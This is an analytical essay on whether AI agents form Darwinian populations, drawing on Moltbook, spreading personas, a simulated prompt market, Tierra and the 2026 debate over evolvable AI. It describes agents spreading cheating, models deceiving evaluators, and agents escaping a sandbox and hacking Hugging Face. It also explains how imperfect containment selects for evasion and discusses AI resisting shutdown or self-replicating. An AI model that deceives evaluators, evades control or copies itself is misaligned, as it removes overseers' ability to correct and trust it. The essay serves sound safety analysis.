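Moltbook, a site like Reddit on which AI agents post and comment, opened in late January 2026. It reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by February 2, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). Observers soon described religions and myths among the agents. These would be examples of culture if the agents had developed them together.

The evidence that AI agents copy one another's posts is weak. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) summarises studies that found agents mainly broadcast, interacted shallowly and had far fewer mutual exchanges than users of human platforms. In a study cited by *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), the top tenth of posts got 96.6 percent of upvotes. Selection could produce such inequality, but upvotes don't show that a post led to others like it.

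People may also have written or prompted some of the most famous posts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour, and cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. It also uses lists of keywords to trace the history of Moltbook's myths. Keywords can show when a theme first appeared, but not whether one agent copied it from another, because two copies of one model may well invent the same myth independently.

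Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported a more serious case, in which roughly 1,200 agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests found one another on a hidden message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, thinks misbehaviour spread among them, but points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. That may partly explain why the agents on the board behaved alike.

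### Spreading personas

Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes chatbot *personas* (characters that a model adopts in conversation) that talked about spirals and their own awakening. Lopez searched at least hundreds of Reddit accounts by hand. Many users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to produce a similar persona, or "spores", files that preserve a particular persona so it can continue in another chat or model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half worked.

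The posts show that people shared these texts, and Lopez's trials suggest that some could produce the intended kind of persona. There is only anecdotal evidence of how often that happened to other users. Lopez had no random sample of users and didn't report how often the same model produced such personas from ordinary prompts.

The timing suggests that the cases had a common cause. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden increase around the start of April, soon after an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Cases declined in August, when OpenAI briefly withdrew that model. Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases, whereas we would expect later cases to trace back to earlier ones if the personas had spread mainly from user to user. Lopez also notes that some users were upset to find that others had the same "insights".

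Readers also disputed the comparison with parasites. One commenter likened it to describing Christianity as a text that infects people, without mentioning what Christians believe. Users who thought a persona was conscious and needed help had an understandable reason to share its messages. But a text can be part of a Darwinian population whatever people's reasons for copying it.

### Scores and the missing family trees

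| What spreads | H | V | S | α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheating among coding agents | Unknown for the style of cheat | Intermediate | Intermediate, because labels and instructions matter too | Intermediate |
| Text in a single chain | High at each step, low over many | Low near an attractor | Doesn't apply, because each text has one successor | None |
| Shared skill | High | High | Probably low | Intermediate |
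| Persona saved in a file | High for the file, lower for its behaviour in another model | Intermediate | Unknown | Low, because a user can keep several |

Skills come closest to the paradigm case because people and agents copy their text exactly, edit it and copy it again. Cheating is the best-documented case of spread, but its heredity is the least certain. Moltbook's posts can't yet be scored, since nobody has shown which posts descend from which others.

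To settle whether the behaviours and texts that spread among AI agents form a Darwinian population, researchers would need a log of what each agent read before it acted and the full text of what it produced. They could give agents different variants at random and check whether what each agent produced resembled the variant it had read more than the others. A group that saw no variant would show how often the behaviour arises by itself. Following each variant's offspring for several generations would show whether some variants consistently left more descendants than others.

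For skills, much of this information could come from ordinary records. The system in *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) saves every version of a skill and records where its changes came from. But public registries don't track which skills are copies of others. *Context Matters* (2026) also found that 21,800 skills listed in marketplaces had disappeared from the repositories that once held them. Where the files survive, shared mistakes can help show which skills are related, as they do for medieval manuscripts. Two skills that do the same job may have separate origins, but if both contain the same misspelled command, one probably descends from the other or both from a common ancestor.

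## What would make AI populations more Darwinian

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a customer-service agent. They all load the same weights and prompt, and the company wipes each agent's memory after every conversation. Nothing one agent does affects later agents, so there are no inherited differences for selection to act on. The company could make this population much more Darwinian without a more capable model, by changing how it copies the agents and what it copies.

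### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose first that agents keep notes on what worked, and that each new agent starts with a copy of an older agent's notes. An agent then reproduces when a new agent gets a copy of its notes. H rises from zero for anything learned on the job, because an agent can pass it on to its offspring. V rises too, since agents with different customers learn different things.

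Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model how much difference this makes to speed. Each individual in their model chooses action *a* with probability f and action *b* otherwise. In each generation the environment favours *a* with probability p, and only individuals that chose the favoured action reproduce, with m offspring each. A lineage's expected growth, on a logarithmic scale, is:

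I(f) = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

A lineage's typical growth is highest when f equals p. If p is 0.9, a lineage with f = 0.5 typically grows 69 percent as much per generation as one with f = 0.9. With selection alone, the better lineage takes about 38 generations to reach half the population if it starts as one individual in a million, and about 56 if it starts as one in a billion. When individuals can learn and pass on what they learned, this waiting time disappears, because every lineage can move towards the right behaviour.

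Faster adaptation doesn't make a population more Darwinian. A lineage that learns can improve without any competitors, and in the Price equation that improvement belongs to the transmission term. Writing back what agents learn gives selection more variation to act on, but selection then accounts for less of the improvement.

The company could also give every agent a slightly different prompt. This raises V directly, and keeping the differences small helps C, since a small edit is less likely to ruin an agent. In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage that generates and tests several variants of itself always adapts faster with more variants, but the gain is modest on hard problems. Even in the best case, it grows only with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 100 variants to 1,000 adds about as much as going from 10 to 100. If the tests reward the wrong behaviour, more variants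 bring the lineage to it sooner. For example, an agent scored on customers' ratings might get better at pleasing customers without solving their problems.

Competition (α) depends on the budget. If the company can afford only 1,000 agents, each new one replaces an old one. If it buys more computers whenever the agents do well, one agent's success does little to limit the others. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) notes that AI instances can generate revenue and attention that finance further instances. Tying each agent's copies to its own earnings would strengthen selection, as long as the earnings reflected the agent's own traits. Otherwise, an agent that happened to get easy customers would multiply through luck, like a possum on a good hill. Assigning customers at random and counting many conversations per agent would reduce the effect of luck and so raise S.

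The last change is for people to stop deciding which agents to copy. Suppose an agent could spend its earnings on computers and start its own copies. This need not raise any of the five scores, because a company that regularly copied its best agents could select just as strongly. But the successful agents would be those that got themselves copied, whether or not the company wanted more of them.

### A market for arithmetic

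Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, combined several of these changes. They ran populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In each round, every agent got the same problem, which involved multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a language model rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, and a new agent started with the rewritten prompt.

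In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but every token an agent wrote cost one unit. Average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent, because agents that wrote less also did less reasoning. Prompts from this market included lines such as "Silence is mandatory". The agents never learned the rules, got no feedback and had no memory, so they can't have been strategising.

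Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version that replaced two randomly chosen agents each round. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 percent. With only ten runs, this could be chance, but the rewriting may also favour prompts that ask for more careful work. If so, about half the improvement in the first market did not come from selection. The collapse in the second market is better evidence of selection, which had to overcome any such tendency. In eight of the second market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral version.

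These prompts score high on V and fairly high on S, since the agents shared a model and a task. H is at least intermediate, because habits such as brevity persisted even though rewriting was free. α is intermediate because there were only 20 places but one agent's earnings didn't reduce another's. C is unknown. The market was also very simple, with no trade or communication, and a program outside the agents did all the copying.

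### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray 1991) describes Tierra, an artificial world of programs that copied themselves. Ray started it with one program of 80 instructions that could only reproduce. Its descendants shared a block of memory with room for about 750 programs of that size, and took turns using the processor. Occasional errors altered them. Ray set no goal for the programs, so a program was fit if it got itself copied.

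He did have to engineer a smoother fitness landscape. Ordinary machine code is so brittle that almost any mutation breaks it, as he explains in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, so he designed a language with only 32 instructions. A jump in this language identifies its destination by a short pattern instead of a numerical address. The system looks nearby for the matching pattern, much as two molecules fit together by shape.

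At first, evolution favoured shorter programs, which take less time to copy. The smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware Messenger. Some short programs had no code for copying themselves. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) explains that they could run a neighbour's code if a pattern in their own code matched one in the neighbour's. These parasites could not take over completely because they needed hosts.

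An arms race followed that required no intelligence or intention. Hosts became immune, and then parasites appeared that could get around the immunity. Hyper-parasites used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves and drove the parasites extinct. With the parasites gone, programs evolved that could reproduce only in cooperating groups, and cheats invaded the groups.

This kind of exploitation required a world in which one program could run another's code. Avida, the later system in which EQU evolved, instead kept its programs in protected memory, as The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* notes. Whether AI agents could exploit one another in a similar way depends partly on what they share, such as files, skills and computing accounts.

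Tierra did not produce ever more complex programs. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured complexity by estimating how many of a program's instructions affect its dealings with other programs. In a run of six billion instructions, program length grew from 80 to 526 instructions, but none of the 26 types he measured was more complex than the ancestor. The ancestor scored about 70, while a type with 397 instructions scored only 34 because the rest of its instructions did not affect those dealings.

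That run gave long programs proportionally more processor time, which removed the penalty for length. In *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, Standish tried milder settings. One setting produced a program nearly twice as complex as the ancestor, but only simple programs appeared towards the end. A common explanation is that programs soon exhaust the opportunities in a simple environment. Scarcity, self-copying and mutation were enough for parasites to evolve, but not for the continuing growth of complexity seen in the history of life.

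Tierra's limits may not apply to language models, because they could start with a much richer set of abilities and act in a much richer environment. Researchers are also still studying simpler systems. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* describes agents with small neural networks that live in grid worlds and change only by mutation, with no set objective.

### Evolvable AI

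Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in April 2026 that today's AI may soon be able to evolve as Tierra's programs did. In their abstract, as reproduced by The Living Library, they define *evolvable AI* as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve by natural selection. Promptbreeder is an example of their breeder scenario. In their ecosystem scenario, variants spread because they persist, gain resources or evade restrictions, which are criteria nobody has chosen.

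They describe several technical routes towards evolvability, which affect different scores:

- Systems can write learned improvements back into whatever people or programs copy next. This raises H for those improvements.
- Adapters, merges and inherited weights let developers keep useful changes and recombine them, which raises H and V.
- Automated searches can vary prompts, models and even learning rules. AutoML-Zero, for example, started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered core ideas of machine learning. Such searches raise V.
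- A language model could work out which function it lacks and take the code from a public library. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to bacteria picking up resistance genes from other species. It raises V, but the borrowed code doesn't come from a parent.
- Agents could reward themselves or deploy themselves, which would take people out of judging and copying.

Self-deployment is the only route that takes the decision to copy away from people. The others can all operate within a breeder scenario, and several already do. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended self-improvement still happens in sandboxes (closed test environments) and that people still provide the maintenance. Boudry and Friederich consider present AI evolution closer to domestication, but the April paper argues that open-weight sharing could make the ecosystem scenario plausible.

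The paper also questions whether breeding AI is as safe as breeding animals. Farmers selected cows for traits such as higher milk production, which don't help them escape, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues add that breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare failures. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks.

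### When containment selects for escape

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* argues that attempts to stop AI systems from reproducing will, unless control is perfect, select most strongly for traits that help them escape it. Antibiotics similarly select for resistance, because resistant bacteria tend to survive. The paper therefore argues that control over AI reproduction should be central, and "absolute and complete".

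Strict but imperfect control selects very strongly for evasion. Suppose each copy of an agent tries to make ten more, and a security system removes 99 percent of them. An ordinary copy then leaves 0.1 offspring on average, while a variant that the system catches only half the time leaves five, a fifty-fold advantage. If the system removed only 60 percent of the ordinary copies, the same variant's advantage would be just 1.25-fold.

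But strict control also leaves fewer chances for an evasive variant to appear. If 1,000 ordinary copies get loose and each leaves 0.1 offspring, they will attempt only about 11,000 copies before they die out. If one attempt in a million produces an evasive variant, the chance that one appears is about 1 percent. If the system removes only 85 percent of copies, each copy leaves 1.5 offspring, the population grows, and an evasive variant will almost certainly appear eventually.

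So control can be imperfect, as long as it keeps the average copy from replacing itself and keeps the number of attempts small. Health workers eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone, though Boudry points out in Quillette that it is the only infectious human disease people have eradicated. An AI agent that could redesign itself would also produce evasive variants far more often than one in a million. And the argument works only if evasion is heritable, which it isn't when a copy escapes because a guard forgot to update some software.

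### Copying is not yet evolution

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) report in *Reply to Boudry* that AI systems copied themselves in tests from 2025 and 2026, in some cases without explicit prompting and in others by exploiting weaknesses in computers. They add that this copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution", though it could allow a move to the ecosystem scenario.

Suppose an agent makes a thousand exact copies of itself, and each copy does the same. Some copies will run on better computers and multiply faster. But all the copies have the same traits, so the covariance between traits and number of offspring is zero, and there is no selection however large the population gets. Ray similarly thought that computer viruses and worms were unlikely to evolve, even though they can copy themselves.

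Copying errors are so rare that the missing variation would have to come from changes the copies make to themselves. An agent that copies only its fixed weights and original prompt can spread without evolving. If it also copies a file of notes it can edit, and some notes help it make more copies, it meets all of Lewontin's conditions.

### Whether a deployment can become a lineage

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, think regulators should look for such differences. They want regulators to ask "Can this system become a lineage?" as well as how capable a model is. They propose assessing five properties of the whole system, including the software around the model.

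They mention Continual Harness, an agent that improves its own scaffold while it works, as a reason for urgency. It fits their five properties only partly:

| Property | Continual Harness |
| --- | --- |
| Creates copies or new instances without people | Partly. It revises its subagents, but a subagent isn't a second agent of the same kind. |
| Keeps prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies in a form that others can inherit | Partly. Changes last through a run, but another agent inherits them only if it starts from them. |
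| Has ways to vary, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging | Yes. It rewrites its prompt, subagents, skills and memory, and can combine this with updates to the model. |
| Faces selection, for example through rewards, benchmarks, markets or evasion | Partly. Results can guide its revisions, but there is one agent and no population. |
| Can act through browsers, cloud services, robots or similar channels | Depends on the deployment. It acts in an environment, which need not include the open internet. |

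Continual Harness is therefore more like one animal that keeps learning than a lineage. An operator could change that by running 100 copies and starting each new copy with the prompt, skills and memory of the most successful one. There would then clearly be inheritance and selection, although people would still control the copying.

Evolution doesn't require the fifth property, free access to the outside world, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents evolved without it. Access matters because it affects which traits can succeed and how easily people can stop the process. The list also leaves out S, C and α. If luck decided which copies spread, a deployment with all five properties would mostly drift. Rana and Singh's properties are a reasonable way to find systems that deserve a closer look, but they don't measure how strong selection is.

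### Changes that push the other way

The simplest way to make agents less Darwinian is to keep their weights fixed and wipe their memories. Other agents then can't inherit what an agent learns, much as children don't inherit a mutation in a parent's skin cell because only the germ line has descendants. Agents can still learn useful things without passing them on. For example, a company could let an agent remember one customer for years and improve as a result, as long as the company never copied that memory into other agents.

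Central release decisions break the link between an agent's success and its reproduction. An instance that performs very well gets no more copies than any other until someone decides to use it as a model for the next version. Selection can continue among the candidates the company tests, so central control moves the population towards the breeder scenario without necessarily weakening selection overall. Giving every agent the same computing budget, whatever it earns, would weaken selection among agents, but the neutral version of Pilgrim and colleagues' market suggests that the population would still change.

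In a stricter proposal, *Robot Evolution* suggests that robots should reproduce only in a central facility, which could test the offspring, limit how many it makes per day and halt production with a "kill switch". This is at least practical, because robots need factories. Software needs only a computer, and the nearest equivalent would be to require cloud companies to refuse to run unapproved copies.

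Rana and Singh would ban agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. They also want developers to sign each variant, so they can revoke it later, and to keep records of how prompts, memories, tools and adapters descend from one another. If computers accepted only signed variants, an agent's unapproved changes could not spread, which would lower the V available to selection. The records would show whether a lineage was forming, though they would not lower any score by themselves. Müller and colleagues similarly recommend that people approve any self-hosting and review adapters and merges before others build on them.

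Uniformity makes a fleet easier to stop as well. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* notes that a coordinated shutdown, or a fault in shared weights, can affect all of a lineage's instances at once. A varied population is more likely to include some instances that survive. But uniformity also means one security flaw can expose every agent, so a company may have good reasons to want some variety.

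Most of these measures depend on an organisation that controls the copies. With an open-weight model, one developer can wipe memories and sign every release while another lets agents keep their notes, earn money and start new agents from the same weights.

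## What a marginal verdict predicts about the traits of AI

Even if AI systems are only a marginal Darwinian population, it may not follow that natural selection can't make them selfish or power-seeking. That depends on why people expected selection to have this effect.

### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known case for expecting AI systems to be selfish is Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Hendrycks argues that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

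Lions illustrate the first premise. A male that kills a rival's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would quickly become rare. Animals help one another mainly when they are related or can expect something in return. Hendrycks thinks advanced AIs would be too unlike us, and would depend on us too little, for either reason to protect people.

The second premise rests on Lewontin's conditions. There will be many different agents, and each generation will resemble the last, because developers modify earlier systems or at least reuse their data and designs. Some agents will also spread more than others. An agent can spread because it is useful, because it merely seems useful, or because a company has built it so deeply into its operations that switching it off would be costly. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that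 must never break it, and companies that refuse to use the first kind may lose to companies that do. Eventually AIs may design their own successors, making hundreds or thousands of modifications an hour.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it increases an agent's own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Even an AI that takes over someone's job can count. This broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming. A spreadsheet program that put bookkeepers out of work would be selfish in this sense, though it would never resist its users. Hendrycks also says that selfishness need not involve power-seeking or self-preservation, since an agent can sometimes spread its information better by giving resources to its offspring or dying for its relatives. He describes the AIs that will be most influential as having no motivation to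 cooperate with humans, but this requires a further argument beyond showing that they spread at some people's expense. AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures* states the conclusion even more strongly, predicting AI systems optimised for their own reproduction "by default".

### Boudry and Friederich's reply

Boudry and Friederich object that "natural selection" changes its meaning between the two premises. Lewontin's conditions cover every kind of selection, including selection by people, but the reasons for expecting selfishness apply only to *blind* selection, in which nobody chooses the criteria and traits that lead to copying become common. Under blind selection, an instinct for self-preservation helps almost everywhere, but when people decide what to copy, the successful traits depend on what those people want.

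Breeders have produced obedient dogs by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding, but others have bred dogs to fight. "Domesticated" therefore means only that people control reproduction, and Boudry and Friederich warn against equating it with "safe". Darwin also described a case between deliberate breeding and natural selection, which he called *unconscious selection*, in which people keep the animals they like best without intending to change the breed. Much of the AI market looks like unconscious selection. Millions of users may keep whichever assistant they enjoy most, and assistants may become more flattering without anyone intending it.

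Hendrycks anticipated the objection and saw little point in separating human choices from natural selection, because people who are formally in control often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also make a technology safer, as it did with aircraft. Pan Am, for example, went bankrupt partly because of legal settlements over the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which revealed serious security failures at the airline. They concede that AI is harder to regulate. Engineers know the main ways a nuclear reactor can fail, such as losing its coolant, but AI has far more uses and its inner workings are much less clear.

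The airline example supports the narrower claim that competition rewards safety when customers can see a failure and know whom to blame. Plane crashes are easy to notice, but users may not notice that an assistant agrees with them too often, or they may like it.

If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for many generations, Boudry and Friederich, like Hendrycks, would expect some to strive for dominance and resist being switched off. They make an exception for AIs intelligent enough to plan their own evolution, because that selection wouldn't be blind either.

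In their reply, the idea that AI evolution is far from the paradigm case fits less well than it seems to with the idea that people's preferences will favour docile AI. If selection among AI systems is too weak to produce selfishness, it is also too weak to produce docility, which would then have to come from training. If selection is strong enough to produce docility, it could produce other traits as soon as the selection criteria changed. A marginal verdict therefore predicts that selection will do little to make AI either selfish or docile, but it doesn't predict that AI will be safe.

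Hendrycks says that anyone who dismisses natural selection in AI has to show that its intensity will be low, because adaptation is slow, agents are few and similar, and competition is limited. Some of this is true of newly pretrained frontier models, but much less of it is of prompts in a search program.

### The 2026 exchange

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry questioned in their April 2026 paper whether people will keep control. In a passage Boudry quotes, they object that his paper with Friederich assumes central control over copying, when users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which open-weight models spread. Boudry replies that having many selectors doesn't make selection blind. He thinks all AI is less likely to converge on one selfish type because the selectors want different things.

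Having many selectors weakens selection for traits that only some people want, but not for traits that help a system spread everywhere, which are the ones that worry Hendrycks. Suppose there are ten equally large groups of users, and one of them makes 10 percent more copies of systems with a certain trait. Averaged over all ten groups, the trait's advantage is only 1 percent. But a trait that makes a system harder to replace might bring 3 percent more copies in every group, and its overall advantage would still be 3 percent.

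Selection also continues after a company releases a model. The company may have chosen it for docility, but online platforms may then favour versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may favour versions that get past filters. Boudry accepts this, but traces the harm to human intentions, as with tobacco companies that make cigarettes addictive. In his view, calling such an AI "selfish" is like saying that a poodle's genes manipulate us into liking fluffy dogs. He is right that the word adds little and may distract from the people responsible. But tracing the harm to people doesn't make the predicted traits any less likely. A platform that measures only time spent could make users dependent on its AI even if nobody there wanted that.

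The April paper warns that selection for intelligence will weaken control. Boudry points out that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control, but a chess program can only choose moves. People select agents for their ability to write code and operate computers, and an agent would need the same skills to evade control. Boudry is right that skills don't give an agent a motive, but they make the agent more dangerous if it gets a motive from another source.

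Müller and colleagues argue that people can judge complex AI only by its behaviour. Boudry answers that this is risky but was true of all domestication until recently. Hidden faults matter for selection only if they affect test results. If an honest model and one that behaves well only during tests get the same score, which becomes more common is a matter of chance. Selection favours the second model only if its dishonesty raises its score, perhaps because it tells the graders what they want to hear.

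Much of the disagreement about deception is over whether it helps an AI system propagate. Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI leverage over people, which could help it gain other abilities, including replication with heritable variation. Boudry thinks that language models only appear to deceive, because they continue stories in the way their training text suggests. He says a deployed model has nothing to gain from fooling anyone, since its propagation doesn't depend on it. When developers find deceptive behaviour, they retrain the model.

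Boudry is right about the stakes in an ordinary chat, because the conversation doesn't affect how many copies of the weights there will be. He is wrong if a company has people rate several candidate models and releases the winner, because a candidate that misleads the raters is copied more, whether or not it has any intentions. Rana and Singh make the related point that deception matters more if deceptive variants can persist and recombine across deployments.

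Müller and colleagues point to the self-copying tests when discussing how soon the danger might arrive, and argue that the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion should guide action. In their April paper, they had asked whether we were approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have controlled AI for its whole history. Müller and colleagues replied that they had only meant that people knew the routes to such a disaster beforehand and could have regulated them more strictly.

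Boudry's comparison is a good reason to doubt that newly escaped AI would already have the drives of a wild organism. One of his readers added that the AI would start with whatever traits people had selected. But how long those traits would last depends more on the number of generations than on the number of years. A variant that leaves 5 percent more copies than its competitors needs about 283 generations to grow from one in a million to half the population. That would take 283 years at one generation a year, but about 12 days at one an hour.

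Boudry thinks that some AI will probably start reproducing in the wild one day, by accident or through malice. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI helping to hunt down the rest. He also notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. That point concerns how much damage such AI would do, but it gives no reason to expect the AI to be harmless, and parasites are themselves products of natural selection.

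The last dispute is about the *precautionary principle*, which Müller and colleagues take from the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that people often apply it only to the risks of a new technology and overlook the harm of doing without it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He allows that a catastrophic risk may call for a different rule. The principle can't be used to predict which traits AI will evolve, only to decide how to act while we don't know. The two sides agree on the most relevant measure, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

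### Drexler on what developers select

Eric Drexler questions whether AI development selects whole systems at all. His essay, AI Prospects' *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, contrasts it with biological evolution, in which an organism has to survive in order to reproduce. AI developers select:

- parameters, such as a network's weights, that reduce errors on training tasks
- architectures that learn efficiently
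- training procedures that reliably produce useful models
- data that lead to the behaviour they want.

None of these criteria rewards a system for its own survival. Training can also improve a failed version of a model by adjusting its weights, whereas an animal that dies young passes nothing on. Many products combine several models that start up for a task and then shut down, so it may be unclear which "self" would have an interest in surviving.

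Drexler still sees risks in AI. He thinks selection favours AI that pleases people, which could damage their judgement and independence much as social media can. Models may also act as if they wanted power or feared death, because they learned from text by people who did. He considers such patterns easier to change than an animal's basic drives.

This describes training well and agrees with the earlier finding that most of the small steps in AI development happen there. It applies less well after training, because whole systems succeed or disappear as companies choose among finished models and customers choose among products. There are too few rounds of this selection to build a survival instinct from nothing, but a company could add many more by repeatedly copying its most profitable agents along with their memories.

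### What weak selection can still change

Boudry and Friederich list the growth of cells inside an animal among their marginal cases of natural selection, yet those cells can give rise to cancer. A mutation makes one cell divide when it should not, and its descendants acquire further mutations. Cells whose mutations help them avoid the immune system or survive a drug become more common, and one lineage can escape the body's de-Darwinization of its cells. Likewise, AI as a whole could be a marginal case even if selection were strong in a few deployments.

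Cancer doesn't build new organs, and most tumours die with the patient, so the next one has to start again. It can still be deadly after relatively few mutations because it uses abilities that healthy cells already have. Cells have to divide and move when an embryo grows or a wound heals, and cancer cells do the same at the wrong time and place.

Language models also learn many abilities from human writing, such as flattery, bluffing and planning, before any selection among finished systems begins. Selection would have to be powerful to create such abilities from nothing, but much weaker selection can make systems that already use them more common. In the simulated market by Pilgrim and colleagues, 25 rounds were enough to make agents much terser and less accurate. Boudry's requirement of thousands of generations of blind selection is plausible for a new and complex drive, but not for a change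 in how often AI systems do something they can already do.

### A model of AI that designs its successors

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, studies selection under human control when AI systems design their own successors. The possible programs form an endless tree. Each program proposes successors with fixed probabilities, and no line ever returns to an earlier program. People don't choose the proposals, but they decide how much computing power each program's descendants get, and this is the program's fitness. One generation changes the population as follows:

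y_n(t + 1) = Σ Q_nm f_m y_m(t)

Here y_n is the amount of program n, f_m is the fitness of program m, and Q_nm is the chance that m proposes n as its successor. The sum runs over all programs m.

Fitness does not have to rise in this model, even though selection never stops. If every program designed a worse successor, the population would get worse. A program's long-run success depends on how fit its descendants are. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. If each starts with one unit, A's line has 3 units after ten generations and B's has 512.

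The result changes if programs can preserve themselves. In what Harris calls *η-locking*, every program has at least a probability η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. With η at 0.1, A's line in the example grows to about 5,900 units in ten generations, nearly all of them locked copies of A, while B's line grows to about 460. Harris proves that with locking and an upper limit on fitness, the population's average fitness approaches the highest value that any line can reach.

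He then supposes that evaluators reward two things:

f = f_C + f_D

f_C is the part of fitness that comes from real capability, and f_D is the part that comes from deceiving the evaluators. The two vary independently, and each is passed on separately. Under the same conditions as before, both parts approach their maximum. If capability can add up to 10 and deception up to 2, the population approaches a fitness of 12. A fully capable but honest program has a fitness of only 10, so the deceptive kind gains on it by a factor of 1.2 per generation. It could grow from one in a million to half of the two kinds combined in about 76 generations.

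Boudry argued that deception is truly Darwinian only if it is heritable, it improves fitness, and deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations. Harris's model meets those requirements even though people control the computing power. Human control therefore doesn't rule out selection for deception if the people in control can be fooled.

Harris assumes that deception increases fitness, so the model doesn't show that it does in reality. If developers catch deception and withdraw resources, f_D becomes negative and selection in the model favours honesty. Suppose a deceptive act adds 2 to fitness when it works and subtracts 8 when evaluators catch it. On average, deception then increases fitness only if evaluators catch less than 20 percent of such acts. Boudry, who observes that developers retrain deceptive models, is in effect claiming that they catch enough of them to make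 deception a disadvantage. But imperfect detection also favours deception that is harder to catch.

The model's programs don't communicate, form alliances, borrow code or respond to what people do. The model also ignores chance, which ties success as closely as possible to a program's own traits, so the result might not hold in a market where luck and distribution matter more. The locked copies provide the faithful heredity that large redesigns would otherwise lack. Nearly all programs are guaranteed to end up close to the best one only if fitness has a limit. Even then, one rare program could do enough harm to outweigh the usefulness of the rest.

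Harris tentatively recommends basing reproduction on automatic tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for fooling human evaluators, but programs could still exploit a badly designed test, as the database scheduler did when it left out nearly all the transactions.

### Sorting the predictions

Predictions about selfish AI differ in how much natural selection they require. In the table, "biased selection" means that people or circumstances consistently favour an existing, heritable trait, even if the population scores poorly in other respects.

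| Prediction | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| AI lineages gradually build a complex new drive to survive and reproduce | A population close to the paradigm case, without human control of copying |
| AI and its defenders go through a long arms race in which selection keeps producing new tactics | A population close to the paradigm case, with control that often fails |
| Assistants become more flattering or harder to give up | Biased selection |
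| Systems that deceive their evaluators become more common | Biased selection, if deception pays more than it costs |
| A model lies or resists shutdown because it imitates people | Neither, because training is enough |
| An agent seeks resources or avoids shutdown because this helps it finish a task | Neither, if it pursues the task persistently |
| AI takes over people's jobs | Neither, because employers need only find it cheaper or better |

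A marginal verdict counts against the first two predictions only while it remains true, and it leaves the other five open. The prediction about resources and shutdown comes from *instrumental convergence*, the argument that survival and resources help with almost any goal. Boudry finds this argument weak, and Drexler stresses that it applies only to systems that act on lasting goals.

In 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. A reader of Boudry's essay cited this as a sign that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed. The incident is evidence that an AI agent can escape human control, but such behaviour can come from training and the pursuit of a task, without any selection among the agents.

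Researchers could test whether selection caused a trait by comparing successive generations of agents that differ in heritable ways. If training alone produced the trait, it should be about as common in the first generation as in later ones. If selection spread it, agents with the trait should leave more copies than agents without it, and that difference should disappear when researchers choose at random which agents to copy.
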